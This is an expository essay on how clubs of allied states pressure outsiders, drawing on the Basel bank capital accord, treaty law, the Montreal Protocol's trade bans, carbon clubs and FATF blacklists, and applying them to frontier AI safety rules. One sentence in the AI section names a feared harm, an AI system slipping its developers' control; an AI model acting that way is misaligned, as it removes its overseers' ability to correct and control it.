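# Whether safety agreements among allied states can bind or pressure outsiders

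## How an agreement can reach states that never signed it

States often settle rules in small groups, because a few like-minded governments can agree on more, and sooner, than two hundred can. Such a group is a club if its members agree on rules among themselves and control who may join. But the states whose conduct worries the members most may stay outside. Governments have long faced the question of what an agreement can do to an outsider, a state that is not a party to it. It came up in ozone policy, money laundering and arms control, and it now comes up in safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI). In banking, for example, regulators in two countries agreed on a rule in January 1987, and eighteen months later a third country, whose bankers had complained loudly, accepted a version of it.

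### A rule for New York and London

Bank capital is a bank's own funds, which absorb losses before depositors and lenders do. More capital makes a bank safer but its loans more expensive. In January 1986, American regulators proposed tying each bank's required capital to the riskiness of its business. Most of those who commented agreed in principle, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (1987), but many objected that foreign rivals not subject to the rule could underprice American banks. *Resolving the regulator's dilemma* (Kapstein, 1989) examines the resulting conflict between two things regulators want, a stable financial system and competitive domestic banks. If a country tightens its rules alone, its financial system becomes more stable but its banks lose market share.

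American bankers had largely Japanese rivals in mind. Tamura (2005), in *Preference Formation, Negotiations and Implementation*, puts Japanese banks' share of international lending in the mid-1980s at more than a third, and they held very little capital against these loans. In the autumn of 1986 the Americans set their own proposal aside and worked out a common standard with the Bank of England. The two sides hoped it would "provide a basis which other countries can follow" (Bank of England, *Agreed proposal of the US Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities and the BoE*, 1987).

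That hope was backed by leverage, because large international banks could hardly do without New York and London. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explains that the International Banking Act of 1978 held foreign banks operating in the United States to requirements equivalent to those for American banks. Japanese bankers suspected a scheme to slow their growth. But according to Tamura, they also saw a real danger of exclusion from both cities, so they argued over terms instead of refusing. American agencies held off making the two-country rules final while the talks widened, so nobody had to carry out the threat.

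Japan still had a strong bargaining position, with seven of the world's ten largest banks. Those banks owned shares that had risen far above their purchase price, and the Ministry of Finance wanted 70 percent of these unrealised gains to count as capital. The American and British standards counted none. At a meeting in June 1987 the Japanese side pointed out that the proposed formula ranked Japanese banks far below American ones, although the rating agency Moody's gave nine of the Japanese banks its top grade and had downgraded many of the big American banks. The Americans compromised, and in September the three countries agreed to count 45 percent. In July 1988 the Basel Committee, a standing group of bank supervisors from the main industrial countries, adopted the Basel Accord, which set minimum capital at 8 percent of risk-weighted assets. The committee cannot enforce the accord across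 borders, but the IMF (1996) reported that some countries with no seat on the committee were applying it.

Japan was an outsider only to the two-country accord. It was an American ally and already sat on the Basel Committee, so it was unusually easy to approach.

### Binding an outsider

The 1987 accord never placed Japan under a legal duty, and a formal treaty between Washington and London could not have done so either. The rule is in the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which has five articles on "third states", its term for outsiders. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without that state's consent. Under Article 35, a third state takes on an obligation only if the parties intend the clause to create it and the third state accepts it expressly and in writing, which is not far from signing.

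A treaty can give outsiders rights more easily than duties. Under Article 36, the parties can grant a right to a particular outsider, a group of states or all states, and the law presumes assent until the outsider indicates otherwise. A state that uses the right must meet the conditions attached to it, so allied states can lawfully offer outsiders conditional benefits. Article 37 makes these arrangements somewhat hard to undo. Once an outsider has accepted a duty, changing it requires the consent of both the parties and the outsider, unless they have agreed otherwise. The parties also need the outsider's consent to revoke a right if they intended that requirement when they granted it. *Treaties and Third States* (1975) treats these articles as a victory for the strict view of consent, which had apparently become the majority position among states. The remaining states wanted only "minor and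 closely controlled liberalizations".

Article 38 allows a treaty rule to bind outsiders if it becomes customary international law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do. The International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, sets out the test in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). There must be a general practice among states, and states must accept that practice as law (*opinio juris*). A treaty rule can record an existing custom, help an emerging one take shape, or lead to a new one if states in general take up the rule and come to regard it as law.

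A club with a new rule would need to create custom from scratch, and the International Law Commission warns against finding lightly that this has happened. In its 1969 North Sea Continental Shelf judgment, the International Court of Justice required "extensive and virtually uniform" practice, including by the states whose interests the rule specially affects. For navigation in coastal waters, those are the coastal states and the states whose flags the ships fly. For a rule about a technology, they would presumably include the states that build it, so a club without some of the main builders would struggle to show that its rule had become custom.

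Members' conduct among themselves is weak evidence that a rule has become customary law, since they may only be following their treaty. Outsiders' conduct counts for more, but only if they act from a sense of legal right or obligation. The United Nations commentary excludes practice motivated solely by political expediency or convenience. An outsider that follows the rule just to keep its market access therefore does not help turn it into law, which is a problem for allies that rely on pressure.

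An outsider can also exempt itself from a customary rule by becoming a persistent objector. To do so, it must object while the rule is still forming and make the objection clear to other states. The exemption lasts as long as the state maintains its objection. The commission's example is the resistance of some states to the 12-mile limit for territorial seas. A state that waits until the rule exists can no longer exempt itself this way, and the doctrine leaves open the question of peremptory norms, the few rules from which no state may depart. Still, objecting early and often takes little effort for a government facing a rival club's rule.

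A group of allied states cannot bind an outsider that refuses to be bound, except perhaps by a route that a determined government would notice and block. It can still put economic pressure on the outsider, and treaty law does little to prevent this. Article 52 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* voids a treaty procured by the threat or use of force in violation of the UN Charter, but it does not mention closed markets or withheld goods. Members' other commitments, such as trade agreements, may limit how they can treat outsiders, but these limits vary from group to group.

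### Pressing an outsider

Clubs reach outsiders through four main channels:

- Conditional access means letting an outsider trade, bank or buy technology with members only if it meets the club's rules. The bank accord worked this way, and so do the trade restrictions on non-members in the ozone treaty.
- Blacklisting means publicly naming non-complying states so that governments or firms treat them worse. The club needs no direct hold over a named state if that state's bankers and investors read the list.
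- Supply denial means refusing to sell outsiders an input they cannot easily make or buy elsewhere. The usual instrument is export controls, laws that forbid or license the sale of listed goods, software or knowledge abroad.
- Diffusion is the spread of a rule to outsiders through imitation, firms' convenience or reputation, without a penalty. Calling this pressure stretches the word a little, though a company that finds one worldwide product cheaper than two versions may feel it as such.

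Real cases combine these mechanisms. Conditional access did much to bring Japan into the Basel Accord. The accord's later spread to countries outside the Basel Committee looks more like diffusion, though some of those countries' banks may also have worried about whether they would be allowed to operate in New York.

Under conditional access, an outsider can keep its business by complying, but supply denial may not offer that option. If members withhold a good simply to slow an outsider down, and would keep withholding it whatever the outsider did, the outsider gains nothing by changing its behaviour and has a strong reason to look for another supplier.

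An outsider can join and take on a member's duties, or comply without joining, as countries outside the Basel Committee did. It can also stay out and carry on as before, or build a parallel bloc, a rival group with its own rules, suppliers or institutions. Its choice depends largely on its outside option, meaning what it can get without joining, such as another market or supplier. Japanese banks, for example, had no good substitute for New York and London.

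Members can encourage an outsider to join or comply by offering a side payment of money, technology or another benefit. They can also soften the rule, as the Americans and British did when they accepted the 45 percent. However, their leverage may weaken over time, because an outsider that expects to lose access has a motive to develop an alternative, and once the alternative exists the next threat is weaker.

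### Would they have done it anyway?

It is hard to establish whether pressure works, as the bank accord shows. Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that agreement came only after the United States used its power in financial markets to remove the status quo as an option. In their account, American politicians placated domestic banks angry about the cost of regulation with an international rule that shifted income away from Japanese competitors.

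Tamura, who interviewed Japanese officials, found more division within Japan. The Ministry of Finance had been trying since the early 1980s to make Japanese banks hold more capital, and the banks had successfully resisted. During the talks, the ministry pushed for lenient treatment of unrealised gains. At home, however, it selectively leaked news of the negotiations and warned bankers that the final terms might be severe, to get them to raise capital sooner. On this account, foreign pressure gave the ministry the means to overcome the banks' resistance.

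The two accounts differ less than they seem to. The ministry's earlier failures suggest that Japan would not have accepted the rule by 1988 on its own, so the pressure probably mattered. The same pressure might have achieved much less if the ministry had opposed the rule. Anyone who knew only that Washington pressed and Tokyo agreed would therefore overestimate the effect of pressure. The same mistake is possible in every case of this kind, because states that comply with a club's rule might have adopted something like it anyway. An outsider may also seem to have changed its position when the rule itself changed, as when Japan accepted a standard that it had helped to rewrite.

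Formal adoption is also a poor guide to conduct. The Tokyo stock market roughly halved after its peak at the end of 1989, which shrank the unrealised gains that Japan had fought to have counted as capital. Tamura reproduces a 1991 estimate by the investment bank Salomon Brothers that Japan's big city banks would average 7.4 percent capital, below the required 8 percent, with the Nikkei share index at 18,500. Japan had signed up to the standard, and in 1992 it put capital requirements into its banking law for the first time. Yet the ministry let banks carry bad loans in the hope that the economy would recover, and when some major banks began to miss the standard, it changed accounting rules to make their ratios look better. Tamura describes this as de facto defection from strict implementation.

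These difficulties are easier to overcome when researchers know what an outsider's government wanted before the pressure began, and whether the outsiders that depended most on the member states changed policy sooner than those that could do without them. Figures on conduct, such as bank capital or chemical output, are better evidence than a count of signatures.

### Why the question arises for AI

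Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. Some of the harms that governments fear, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks or a system that slips its developers' control, would spread beyond the country where the model was built. Rules that cover only allies therefore leave part of the danger in place. They also raise the same complaint American banks made in 1986, that anyone who accepts the rule loses business to competitors who don't. In AI the fear is of racing, which means cutting safety work to avoid falling behind a competitor.

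Allied states have leverage over outsiders because their firms, together with those in the United States, dominate several steps in making the most advanced specialized chips. Such chips provide most of the processing power needed to train and run frontier AI models. Members of an AI safety club would accept safety rules for frontier AI and try to use their shared leverage to make outsiders comply too. They would have a harder time than the bank regulators had. Japan was a friend that badly needed access to New York's financial markets, whereas China is a rival with strong reasons to build its own supply of chips. Compliance would also be harder to check. Supervisors can work out a bank's capital from its accounts, despite some disputes over the accounting, but a skipped safety test or an undeclared training run may leave foreign inspectors very little evidence.

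## Trade penalties on non-members in the ozone treaty and carbon pricing

The Montreal Protocol, negotiated in 1987, phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Its Article 4 restricts trade with states that have not joined. The governments that negotiated it thus wrote their threat into the treaty, whereas in the bank talks of the same year the threat of exclusion from New York and London stayed in the background.

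The negotiators were worried about free-riding. A tonne of these chemicals does the same damage wherever it is released, so an outsider would get a repaired ozone layer without cutting its own emissions. It might also attract the factories that members were closing. The protocol took effect on 1 January 1989. By 2009 every state had ratified it, according to the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer*.

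### Article 4, step by step

The treaty first covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, foams, sprays and electronics cleaning, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. The 1987 wording of *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), gave each party one year from the treaty's start, until January 1990, to ban imports of these chemicals from countries outside the treaty.

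The 1987 text banned developing-country members from exporting the chemicals to non-members starting in January 1993, but rich members, which made most of the chemicals, could still export them. Rich members did have a reason to stop, as the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains. Each member had a ceiling on consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, and from 1993 it could no longer subtract exports to non-members. Every tonne sold to a non-member therefore counted against the member's own ceiling. Members later amended the treaty, and the amended text from UNEP requires every party to ban these exports from January 1993.

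The treaty next covered goods containing the chemicals. UNEP's *Annex D* (1991) lists car air conditioners, refrigerators and freezers, non-medical aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and pre-polymers (ingredients for plastic foam). The list took effect on 27 May 1992, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *New Annex to the Montreal Protocol* (1993). Members that had not objected to the list then had a year to stop importing these goods from non-members.

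The widest measure never took effect. Article 4 required the parties to decide within five years whether they could also restrict goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, which at the time ranged from circuit boards to flash-frozen food. A panel of experts found in 1993 that traces would be very expensive to detect in some products and impossible to detect in others, including electronics cleaned with CFCs. The parties concluded in UNEP's *Decision V/17* that such a ban was not feasible "at this stage". Trade restrictions proposed for AI could meet the same difficulty, since it is rarely possible to tell from a finished product which model helped to make it.

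Members also had to discourage exports to outsiders of technology for making or using the chemicals, and could not give new subsidies, credits or guarantees for such exports. Equipment for recycling the chemicals or developing substitutes was exempt.

Paragraph 8 let outsiders avoid the bans without joining. If a meeting of the parties found that an outsider fully complied with the controls and had submitted data to prove it, members could trade with it as usual. Colombia used this route, and UNEP's *Decision IV/17B* exempted it from the bans, starting on 1 January 1993, until its own membership took effect. UNEP's *Decision IV/17C* gave other outsiders a provisional exemption from the export bans if they sent in a declaration and data by 31 March 1993. The export bans were therefore a form of supply denial that an outsider could end by changing its behaviour.

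The same penalties helped the treaty grow. When members added new chemicals by amendment, a party that had not accepted the amendment counted as an outsider for those chemicals. UNEP's *Decision IV/17A* set 10 August 1993 as the start of the ban on exporting one group of these chemicals to outsiders.

### Why South Korea, China and India joined

South Korea is the best evidence that the trade bans put pressure on outsiders. The OECD reports that Korea's CFC output rose from 36 percent of its consumption in 1989 to 52 percent in 1990, and that self-sufficiency was probably within reach. Early estimates of the cost of switching away from CFCs were also far higher than the aid Korea could expect. But its electronics industry exported $13.5 billion of goods in 1989, and the trade provisions threatened the industry's access to the American and European markets. Korea joined the treaty on 27 February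 1992.

The threat to those electronics came mainly from the ban on goods made with CFCs, which the parties dropped the year after Korea joined. Members could not have enforced the ban, but nobody could be sure of that in 1992, so the threat may still have helped to bring in an important outsider.

Lee and Whang (2006), in *Identifying Complementary Measures to Ensure the Maximum Realisation of Benefits*, give a more flattering account. Korea could have delayed its controls as a developing country under the treaty's rules. Instead it passed a law in January 1992 and banned imports of the main CFCs and halons that May, which they attribute to evidence that the ozone layer was thinning faster than expected. They also note that products using CFCs had become unsalable in most export markets. Concern for the ozone layer and for exports both favored early controls, so Korea's conduct alone doesn't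 show how much each mattered.

China and India had less to lose from the trade bans, and the controls would have hurt them more. By 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India four, and hundreds of millions of their citizens did not yet own a refrigerator. Both governments held that rich countries had caused the problem and should pay to fix it. In 1989 China's environment commissioner proposed an international fund. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the agreed extra cost of complying. They budgeted $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million to cover the entry of China and India. China ratified in 1991 and India in 1992.

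Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, concludes that these side payments were the dominant factor for both countries and that the threat of sanctions came second. Pfluger's account of Chinese industry is especially useful because it compares firms under the same government. Large sectors such as refrigeration earned a lot from exports and wanted to keep their foreign customers. Small sectors such as foam sold mostly at home and had no foreign buyers pushing them to change, so their motive came from the Fund's money.

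India was more reluctant. About two-thirds of its users were small or informal businesses, which officials did not know how to find or regulate. The government also feared depending on foreign firms for the substitutes, so it pressed for the technology as well as the money. Indian scientists and environmental officials, unlike their Chinese counterparts, saw little to gain from the issue. India joined anyway, in Pfluger's view because membership was the best way to get the aid and avoid the trade bans.

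The timing also suggests that the bans alone don't explain why countries joined. Governments had known about the penalties since 1987, and the import ban began in 1990, yet the OECD found that very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before the London meeting. By June 1991, thirteen more had joined and the treaty had 71 members, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. Brack, who wrote a book on the trade provisions, argues that they played a significant part in attracting signatories. The OECD says it cannot separate the causes, but suggests a plausible sequence in which the Fund brought in China and India, leaving so small a market outside the treaty that the bans made joining worthwhile for almost everyone else.

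Cheap substitutes helped throughout. In October 1986 DuPont, the main American producer, said that alternatives could be on sale in volume within five years, given the right incentives. DeSombre (2000) points out in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* that companies that made CFCs also developed many of the replacements, so a worldwide phase-out would create customers for their new products. American firms expected strict rules at home and wanted their foreign competitors under the same ones, much as American bankers had. The switch cost far less than many had predicted. Texas Instruments saved more than $300,000 a year by redesigning its production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning.

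Much of this good news came after the key governments had decided, so it explains the speed of the phase-out better than which countries joined. But it made every later decision easier. If substitutes had been expensive, the same bans and Fund would probably have attracted fewer countries.

### Members that did not comply

Developing countries that joined the treaty could keep using CFCs and halons for a time, because it gave them ten extra years to comply. OECD figures show that China's consumption of these chemicals nearly doubled between 1986 and 1994, while India's almost tripled. This growth was legal, but smuggling also reached an estimated 20,000 tonnes a year by the late 1990s.

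The worst known breach came after 2010, the deadline for developing countries to end CFC production apart from a few exempt uses. In 2018 scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that emissions of CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. The following year a team led by Matthew Rigby used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace around half of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

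China had been a member for two decades and had received more from the Multilateral Fund than any other country. Article 4 did not apply, because it restricts trade only with non-members. For members that break the rules, the treaty relies mostly on reporting, advice and aid, with suspension as a remote possibility. Publicity and Chinese enforcement seem to have worked, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to roughly their earlier level. But the scientists could detect the breach only because CFC-11 leaves a trace in the air.

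In a smaller case, South Korea exported HCFCs, an early substitute that the treaty also controls, to a state that had not accepted the relevant amendment. It exported 37 tonnes in 2008 and 18.2 tonnes in 2009. UNEP records this as a breach of the ban on trade with outsiders. The parties took no further action once Korea promised to stop.

### When joining pays

In a simple model that economists use to explain these decisions, an outsider joins if *L* + *S* is greater than *C*. *L* is what it loses in trade each year by staying out, *S* is the side payment it would get for joining, and *C* is the cost of complying minus any benefit it gets from its own compliance.

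An invented country exports refrigerators to the club. Staying out would cost it $3 billion a year in lost trade, complying would cost $4 billion, and the club offers $1.5 billion. The country joins because the trade it keeps and the club's offer total $4.5 billion, more than the cost of complying. If a rival market absorbed half of the lost trade, the country would stay out. The table shows this change and two ways to reverse it. The figures are illustrative.

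| Situation ($ billion a year) | Trade loss *L* | Side payment *S* | Cost *C* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival market | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 | Joins (4.5 against 4.0) |
| Rival market absorbs half the lost trade | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 | Stays out (3.0 against 4.0) |
| Rival market, larger side payment | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.0 | Joins (4.3 against 4.0) |
| Rival market, cheaper substitutes | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Joins (3.0 against 2.5) |

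Doubt about enforcement weakens the threat just as a rival market does. If the outsider thinks there is only an even chance that members will close their markets, its expected loss is also $1.5 billion, and it stays out.

South Korea had a large *L* because it depended on exports. *S* mattered more for China and India, which had huge home markets. The rival market is also why it made sense to pay those two first. Outside the club, they could have bought goods that it refused and sold chemicals to other outsiders. Once they joined, the remaining outsiders had more to lose by staying out.

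The comparison leaves out prestige, ideology and quarrels between ministries, all of which mattered in India, and it treats *L* as fixed.

### A club for carbon

Climate change presents the same free-rider problem with much higher costs. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) first considers what countries would do without an agreement. If countries differ only in size and each acts only in its own interest, each sets a carbon price equal to its share of world output times the worldwide damage from a ton of carbon dioxide. A country with a tenth of world output would set its price at a tenth of that damage. Averaged across actual countries, the price would be about 12 percent of the efficient one.

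A treaty that relies on goodwill does little better. The economist Scott Barrett studied self-enforcing agreements, which countries want to stay in even though no outside authority can make them. He found that when many countries share a global problem, stable agreements tend to have few members.

A simple example shows why. Suppose all countries are identical and each unit of emission cuts is worth 1 to every country. Cutting *q* units costs a country *q*²/2. A country acting alone cuts one unit. Members of a coalition count each other's benefits, so in a group of four each cuts four units. Each member then gets 16 in benefits at a cost of 8, a net gain of 8. If one leaves, the other three cut three units each. The country that left gets 9 from their cuts and 1 from its own, at a cost of 0.5. Its net gain is 9.5, so it is better off leaving. In a group of three, staying and leaving both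 yield 4.5, and in a pair each country prefers to stay. Nordhaus also finds that only coalitions of two or three are stable, however many countries there are. Ten identical countries form five pairs, with an average carbon price one-fifth of the efficient level.

Larger coalitions need what Nordhaus calls an external penalty, a penalty from another relationship, such as trade. Barrett's review of existing treaties found that very few got countries to do much more for a global public good than they would have done alone, and that those that did used external penalties.

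Nordhaus proposed a club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price, for example $25 a ton, and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from outsiders. Each member could reach the price through a tax, tradable permits or both. He used a computer model with fifteen regions to test carbon prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a ton with tariffs from zero to 10 percent. Without a tariff, the only stable coalitions made minimal emissions cuts. With a fairly low tariff, most regions joined as long as the carbon price was no higher than about $50. Above that, the cost of complying began to exceed the penalty.

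The model assumes that governments maximise national economic welfare and that outsiders do not retaliate with tariffs of their own. Critics regard the second assumption as the model's weakest point. Retaliation does not necessarily make joining less attractive to an outsider, but it makes the penalty more expensive for members. If punishing a large outsider costs members more than its cooperation is worth, they will be tempted to drop the penalty, and an outsider that foresees this can ignore the threat.

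Nordhaus's answer was to change trade law so that club members could impose the tariff and outsiders could not lawfully retaliate. That would require the consent of many of the governments the tariff was meant to hit. Size is a better defense against retaliation. A club that covers most of the world economy does little of its trade with outsiders, while each outsider does most of its trade with the club, so retaliation harms the club little. A small club depends on trade with outsiders more than they depend on trade with it. The penalty therefore works worst when the club is just starting and best once most countries have joined. The ozone treaty overcame this early weakness partly by paying its largest outsiders.

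### Europe's carbon border charge

The European Union (EU)'s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism is the closest thing to a working test. It charges importers for the carbon emitted in producing iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity abroad. The charge is based on the price of EU emission permits, minus any carbon price the producer has already paid at home. After two years in which importers only had to report emissions, the definitive phase began in January 2026.

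This is a mild penalty compared with Nordhaus's tariff. It covers a narrow range of goods, such as steel and cement, and a country that sells none of them to the EU can ignore it. An exporter with both clean and dirty plants can send its clean steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, so rival markets weaken this penalty too. The charge is also phasing in slowly, up to 2034, as European producers lose their free permits. Importers can buy certificates for their 2026 imports only from February 2027, so all the responses from foreign governments so far came before anyone had paid the charge.

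The deduction gives those governments a clear incentive to price carbon themselves. The exporter pays for the carbon in steel bound for Europe either way, and a government that sets its own carbon price keeps money that would otherwise go to the EU. But a domestic carbon price normally applies to all of a country's steel, including steel that is never exported, so it can still cost far more than the charge on exports.

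Several governments moved after the EU proposed the charge in 2021:

- Türkiye, which sends about two-fifths of its goods exports to the EU, passed a climate law in July 2025 that provides for an emissions trading system.
- China extended its national carbon market from power stations to steel, cement and aluminium in March 2025.
- Brazil adopted a law for a national carbon market in December 2024, and India has been setting up a carbon credit trading scheme for heavy industry.
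- The United Kingdom, which already had a carbon market, chose to introduce its own border charge from 2027 and agreed in May 2025 to work towards linking its market with the EU's.

Some of the same governments also fought the charge, as did others. India has objected to it for years. Russia opened a case against it at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2025, and that July the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, China, India and Russia, condemned it as unilateral and discriminatory. The United States used its bargaining power in a broader trade deal, and in an August 2025 joint statement the EU agreed to work on applying the charge more flexibly.

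It is unclear how much of the carbon pricing the charge caused. The case that it had an effect is strongest for Türkiye, which depends heavily on the European market, but officials there had been preparing for carbon trading, with World Bank support, since well before the EU proposed the charge. China had long planned to extend its carbon market beyond power stations and sells only a small part of its steel to the EU. Its choice of steel, cement and aluminium matches the European list, but these are also among the largest industrial sources of emissions in China. Brazil had debated its law for years.

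As with Japan's bank rules, outside pressure seems to have strengthened officials who already wanted the policy. The charge probably affected when countries adopted carbon prices, which industries they covered and how much effort exporters put into measuring their emissions. It is harder to argue that any large country has a carbon price only because of the charge. Adopting a carbon price also doesn't mean the policy is strict, since a permit in China has cost a small fraction of one in Europe.

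### What trade law allows

Any trade penalty on outsiders must take account of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on trade in goods. The OECD reviews the GATT provisions that the ozone bans might breach. Article I requires a member to extend any advantage it gives one country's product to like products from all other members, so a ban that applies only to non-parties looks like discrimination. Article XI forbids most outright bans on imports and exports. Article III requires equal treatment of foreign and domestic goods once the foreign goods have entered the country.

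A breach can still be lawful under the general exceptions in Article XX. One relevant exception covers measures necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health. The other covers measures to conserve exhaustible natural resources, provided the state also restricts its own production or consumption. Under either exception, the measure must not discriminate arbitrarily between countries in the same situation or serve as disguised protection for domestic industry.

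The WTO's Appellate Body applied that test to a US ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles in the way the United States required of its own fleet. In 1998 it accepted the ban's aim but ruled against the ban, partly because the United States had insisted on essentially its own method and had negotiated seriously with some countries but not others. In 2001 it accepted a revised version that allowed other, comparably effective methods.

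By that standard, Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol is well designed. Members restricted their own industries too, negotiations were open to every country, and a country that complied could escape the bans without joining. No WTO member challenged Article 4 in a dispute. By 1997 only 24 countries remained outside the treaty, with about 120 million people in total and no significant producer or consumer of ozone-depleting substances among them, so few countries were left that might bring a case.

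Nordhaus's tariff would be much harder to defend. It would fall on shoes and furniture as well as steel, and a government would struggle to show that a tariff on shoes conserves the atmosphere. It would probably also break members' promises not to raise tariffs above agreed limits, which is why Nordhaus wanted the law changed first.

The EU's charge lies between the two. The EU can argue that it treats foreign steel like European steel and gives credit for carbon prices paid abroad. Opponents can reply that the EU gives no credit for regulations that cut emissions without a price, and that European producers still receive some free permits. A clear answer may take years. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses in the first round can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved.

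Governments that restrict trade for security reasons usually rely on a different provision, Article XXI, and trade restrictions proposed for AI would probably rest on it too. It lets a state take action that it considers necessary for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations. This gives states wide latitude, but in a 2019 case about Russian limits on Ukrainian transit, a WTO panel held that judges may check whether such an emergency exists.

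## Blacklisting by the Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the international rules against money laundering, the disguising of criminal proceeds as honest income. It has about forty members and no founding treaty. Its rules are recommendations, and the worst penalty for most countries it faults is a place on a public list. Even so, nearly every country now has laws that follow them. The usual explanation is that banks do less business with any listed country, so governments change their laws to stay off the list. Researchers have looked for this drop in business in financial data and disagree about whether it occurs.

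### How the FATF came to judge 200 jurisdictions

The United States made money laundering a crime in the 1980s, during its war on drugs. In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, the political scientist Julia Morse said the US government then wanted other countries to follow because American banks would be at a disadvantage if they alone had to screen their customers, and launderers could use banks elsewhere. In 1989 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, founded the FATF with the European Commission and eight other countries, giving it an initial mandate of one year.

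The FATF issued forty recommendations in 1990 and added rules on terrorist financing after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Governments write the recommendations into national law, which requires banks to do much of the monitoring. Banks must verify their customers' identities, examine risky customers more closely and report suspicious transactions. Regulators fine banks that fail to do so, and these fines came to close to $2 billion in 2021, according to Morse's UCLA talk.

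Members at first relied on reviewing one another, and these evaluations still underpin the system. Each country is reviewed about once a decade. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes the procedure. About five experts in law, finance and policing study the country's rules and then spend about ten working days there. They grade its laws and, since 2014, how well those laws work in practice. At least 27 weeks after the visit, the FATF's members debate the experts' report and settle its wording.

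The FATF was slow to name countries in public. *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020) reports that FATF members could not at first agree even on a list of countries with good systems. In 2000 they nevertheless published a list of about fifteen non-cooperative countries and territories, including Russia, Israel, the Philippines and Liechtenstein, and they added eight more in 2001. Some of these governments complied, some complied in part and others did not. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund strongly criticised the process. The FATF soon stopped adding names and removed the last one in 2006.

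The present system dates from 2010. Countries on the grey list have serious gaps in their controls but have promised to close them under FATF monitoring. The black list is for countries that have not made enough progress or will not cooperate. The FATF updates both lists every February, June and October. A country with a certain number of failing grades becomes eligible for listing, but has some time to improve before the FATF names it. The FATF has asked its members to take countermeasures against only two countries, Iran and North Korea. These measures restrict or end financial dealings with them. Myanmar has been on the black list since 2022, but the FATF asks only for closer checks on business with it.

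Most of the countries the FATF judges are not members. They belong to one of nine regional bodies, whose members promise to meet the FATF's standards and evaluate one another against them. This network covers some 200 jurisdictions, a term that includes territories such as the Cayman Islands, which regulate their own banks but are not states. The regional bodies give outsiders representation and some experience as judges, but the FATF's own members still write the rules. Morse said that early on these members simply told outsiders to comply, whether or not those outsiders had helped to make the standards.

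### Banks as enforcers

In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) argues that the lists have force because banks and investors penalize listed countries without any government ordering them to. She calls this unofficial market enforcement.

A bank must take more care with risky customers, and one sign of risk is the country a customer comes from or sends money to. Nobody agrees on how to measure a country's risk of money laundering, but the FATF's list gives banks a simple measure to enter in their risk models. Payments to and from a listed country then take longer and cost more. Some foreign banks close the accounts they hold for banks in that country, because the profits from a small market don't cover the cost of the checks.

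Local banks then have a reason to lobby their own government for stricter regulation, which banks rarely do. In the Philippines, firms that handle money sent home by workers abroad also pressed for reform. The roles were reversed under the Basel Accord, when Japan's finance ministry used foreign pressure to move reluctant banks. In Turkey, a FATF member, domestic lobbying was not enough, and the government changed its policy only after the FATF threatened to suspend its membership.

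The spread of laws against terrorist financing fits this account. About twenty countries had strong laws in 2009, and more than a hundred had them six years later. According to Morse's UCLA talk, none of the countries that were later listed had such a law in 2009, compared with about 20 percent of those that were never listed. Almost all listed countries had passed one within five years of listing, while unlisted countries had about a 25 percent chance of doing so. Germany and Brazil, which the FATF never listed, were slower to act than many poorer countries.

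These figures leave little doubt that listing leads to legislation. They are weaker evidence that pressure from banks is the reason, because the FATF often tells a listed country to pass such a law to get off the list. A government might comply out of embarrassment. But Morse also found that countries for which cross-border banking was especially important acted quickest, as one would expect if they feared losing money.

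### Looking for the missing money

Morse tested the financial effect of listing on cross-border bank liabilities, which mostly reflect lending and deposits between banks in different countries. She used quarterly data for 2010 to 2015 from the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks. She compared a country's liabilities while it was on a list with the same country's liabilities when it was not, allowing for a time trend and for conditions such as inflation, growth and debt. Listing was associated with a fall of 0.157 on a logarithmic scale, or about 14.5 percent. This is large compared with the median fall of about 10 percent during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009.

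Case-Ruchala and Nance reran the model and found that it included only 10 of the 47 listed countries. The calculation drops any quarter missing even one of the economic indicators, which left 656 of 3,288 observations. They first removed the indicators but kept the same small sample, and the estimate hardly changed. They then ran the comparison without the indicators on all the quarters this made usable, which gave 2,680 observations and included all 47 countries. The estimated fall shrank to about 3 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also found no effect on cross-border investment in securities.

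In later work they extended the data to 2020 and used a newer method designed for cases where countries are listed at different times. They again found no significant effect, but the estimate was very imprecise, with a plausible range from a fall of about 35 percent to a rise of about 26 percent. Morse's figure is well inside that range. Their work suggests that her estimate is fragile, but it does not rule out that listing does real harm.

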